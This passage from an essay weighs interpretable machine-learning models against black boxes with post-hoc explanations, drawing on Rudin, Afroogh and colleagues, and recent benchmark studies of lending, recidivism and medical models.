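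Such searches can take impractically long in the worst case, but a program called CORELS finished one on records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. Its model predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence that COMPAS gains little from its extra inputs, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. However, Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

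Rudin suggests two rules that governments could impose. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. An organisation could satisfy the weaker rule by reporting a poorly tuned alternative, but a reviewer could then try to build a more accurate one.

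### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes did, and that an additive model from a team she belonged to won a prize.

Broader comparisons also suggest that interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which black-box ensembles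 were more accurate by only a limited amount. In a test by its own developers, the interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched black boxes on two datasets and did slightly worse than XGBoost on another.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, since half a percentage point is 5,000 decisions for a lender with a million applicants. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets and got the best results from pipelines that combine several kinds of model, which are among the hardest to interpret. However, its ranking is based on how often one model beats another, so it does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a simpler model.

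The answer also depends on how thoroughly the bank searches for an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) consistently did best when the task was to predict a quantity. For yes/no outcomes such as loan default, no method was consistently best, and the measurable characteristics of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best. Methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train.

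When one interpretable model is inaccurate, another may be accurate, so a bank that has tried only one has not shown that it needs a black box. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of three coin tosses come up heads. An additive model with terms for single tosses and pairs of tosses gets at least one of the eight possible combinations wrong, but a decision tree with eight leaves gets them all right.

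Models described as interpretable can also be hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with pair terms often learn surfaces too irregular to check against what experts know. His alternative restricts each pair term to a smooth, lopsided bell shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. Comparisons that count every additive model as interpretable may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by using a model that people can check.

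Even a readable model may be only one of several accounts of the data. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), additive models with similar accuracy can show noticeably different patterns. Two banks could fit equally accurate models to the same loan data and give an applicant different reasons for a refusal, each an accurate description of that bank's model.

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. One identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adding up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers built them from. The matches are part of the computation rather than a post-hoc account of it. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a person who sees two matched patches may not know which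 shared features produced the match.

Rudin's paper does not discuss models that write text. Afroogh and colleagues say research on the internals of large language models may someday help people build interpretable ones. On that view, the bank could replace its scoring model with an interpretable one today, but not its language-model assistant.

### The proposal to verify outputs instead

Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations meant to win end users' trust. They argue that a detailed explanation overloads people, while a simple one omits or misstates what the model does. They also extend Rudin's dilemma. If a surrogate is complete and faithful, the original was never really a black box. If the surrogate is incomplete or unfaithful, they say, people need another model to explain how it relates to the original, then another to explain that one, and so on without end.

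The second half of this argument is weak. A tester can measure how far a surrogate departs from the original without building another surrogate. A partial explanation can also be exactly right. In the loan model, "A steady job is enough for approval" is true of every applicant, although it does not reproduce any of their scores.

Their alternative has four parts:

| Part | What it involves |
|---|---|
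| Interactive AI | Domain experts help to develop the system, test its outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance |
| AI Epistemology | Researchers work out when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge |
| User-Sensible AI | Professionals pass on verified outputs in a form that suits each group, as a doctor does for patients |
| Model-Centered Interpretability | Developers study a model's internals to correct and improve it, without claiming to explain the world |

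The first part of the proposal matters most in practice. It includes standard tests for each field, expert review panels, certificates based on performance under controlled conditions, and audit trails that record accuracy in different settings. For agents, the proposal adds tamper-resistant logs, along with rules that software enforces while the agent runs.

Afroogh and colleagues compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), a painkiller that people have used safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Clinical tests established that it was effective. Patients rely on it because they trust doctors and pharmacists. Under the proposal, end users would rely on certified AI outputs in the same way.

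One could instead ask experts to check the explanations. Afroogh and colleagues object that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a good objection to relying on experts who judge an explanation by whether it sounds right, but it does not apply to a tester who changes the input and finds that the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

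### Where verified outputs fall short

The comparison with acetaminophen works best for a fixed product with a measurable effect. Every packet of acetaminophen contains the substance that researchers tested, but developers keep updating models, and the people the models assess also change. A model's certificate would have to specify the version and conditions it covers, and would lapse when either changed.

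It would also cover only what the experts tested. The sepsis alarm's test on 59 patients, with no misses, supported a claim about one group. To make the same claim separately for 20 groups, a hospital would need 1,180 patients and no misses, and would have to start again after a major update. Interpretable models also need outcome tests, but readers can see how these models treat a group missing from the test sample.

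Verification against outcomes requires known outcomes, but a bank learns only slowly whether the loans it makes are repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even plentiful outcomes can mislead, since more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pneumonia model's finding that asthma patients were at low risk.

Expert review can catch faults that a simple accuracy score misses. A doctor who saw the model recommend sending an asthma patient home, for example, might well have objected. But experts miss faults too. In the experiment that Afroogh and colleagues cite, a biased model misled clinicians despite its heatmaps, and the clinicians did no better when they saw only its predictions. The result is evidence against relying on heatmaps, but it is equally a problem for a plan in which experts check outputs without them.

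The proposal also does little for someone who wants to contest a decision. Unlike a patient taking a painkiller, who mainly wants it to work, a rejected loan applicant may want to know why she was refused. A certificate that the model is right 95% of the time would not show whether her job or her debt counted against her. A loan officer could give a reason based on professional experience, but if the model used a different one, that answer might not satisfy the US and EU rules described earlier.

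Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that experts bring the biases of their disciplines and may legitimately disagree, and that powerful interests could capture the certifying bodies. They add that reviews could delay deployment and that people without access to certified experts could lose out.

### The defence of post-hoc methods

The best defence of LIME, SHAP and heatmaps is that they produce, with little effort, hypotheses that somebody can then test. They can do this without being complete or always correct. Outcome verification can pass a model that relies on a shortcut if the test data contain the same shortcut, as the horse photographs did. Someone has to suspect the tag in those photographs before they can move it and measure the effect, and a heatmap can prompt that suspicion.

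Two of the critics' own examples support this defence. Rudin describes a network that used the word "portable", which indicates the type of equipment, on chest X-rays, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. That is too optimistic, because people in the debugging experiments often missed shortcuts they did not suspect beforehand. Afroogh and colleagues describe detectors of toxic language that flag harmless comments because they mention Muslims. They argue that an explanation would mask this fault by presenting the word as an important feature. But a developer who saw that word highlighted in a harmless comment would have good reason to replace it and run the detector again.

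An explanation can also become partial evidence once someone has checked it. Running the model once confirms a counterfactual, and a solver can sometimes prove that a set of features guarantees a decision. These results are true of the model even though they do not explain all of it, and they may be enough for a refused applicant or a safety reviewer. The defence is weaker for raw attributions, because the impossibility theorem limits what anyone can conclude from them about small changes to an input.

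Afroogh and colleagues accept much of this. They call attributions "hypothesis-generating hints" at best. They want developers to keep using LIME, SHAP and gradient methods for debugging, but they reject presenting the results to end users as reasons to trust a decision.

### The remaining disagreement

All sides therefore agree that a developer may use an attribution to look for faults. Rudin would prefer an interpretable model if it performs well enough, as would Afroogh and colleagues. The sides differ most when nobody has found such a model. Rudin says she has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a black box, so she would first keep looking for an interpretable model. Afroogh and colleagues would allow the black box if experts had verified its performance. Defenders of post-hoc methods would add tested explanations to that verification, because outcomes alone may not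 show why the model succeeds or when it will fail.

Better comparisons could narrow the empirical part of this dispute by measuring how much accuracy a readable model loses on a given task and how many faults each kind of review catches. The other part concerns what an organisation owes the people it makes decisions about. Verified outputs could be enough if it owes them only a reliable decision, but if it also owes them the reasons for that decision, someone has to find out what the model used, by reading the model or by testing an explanation of it.
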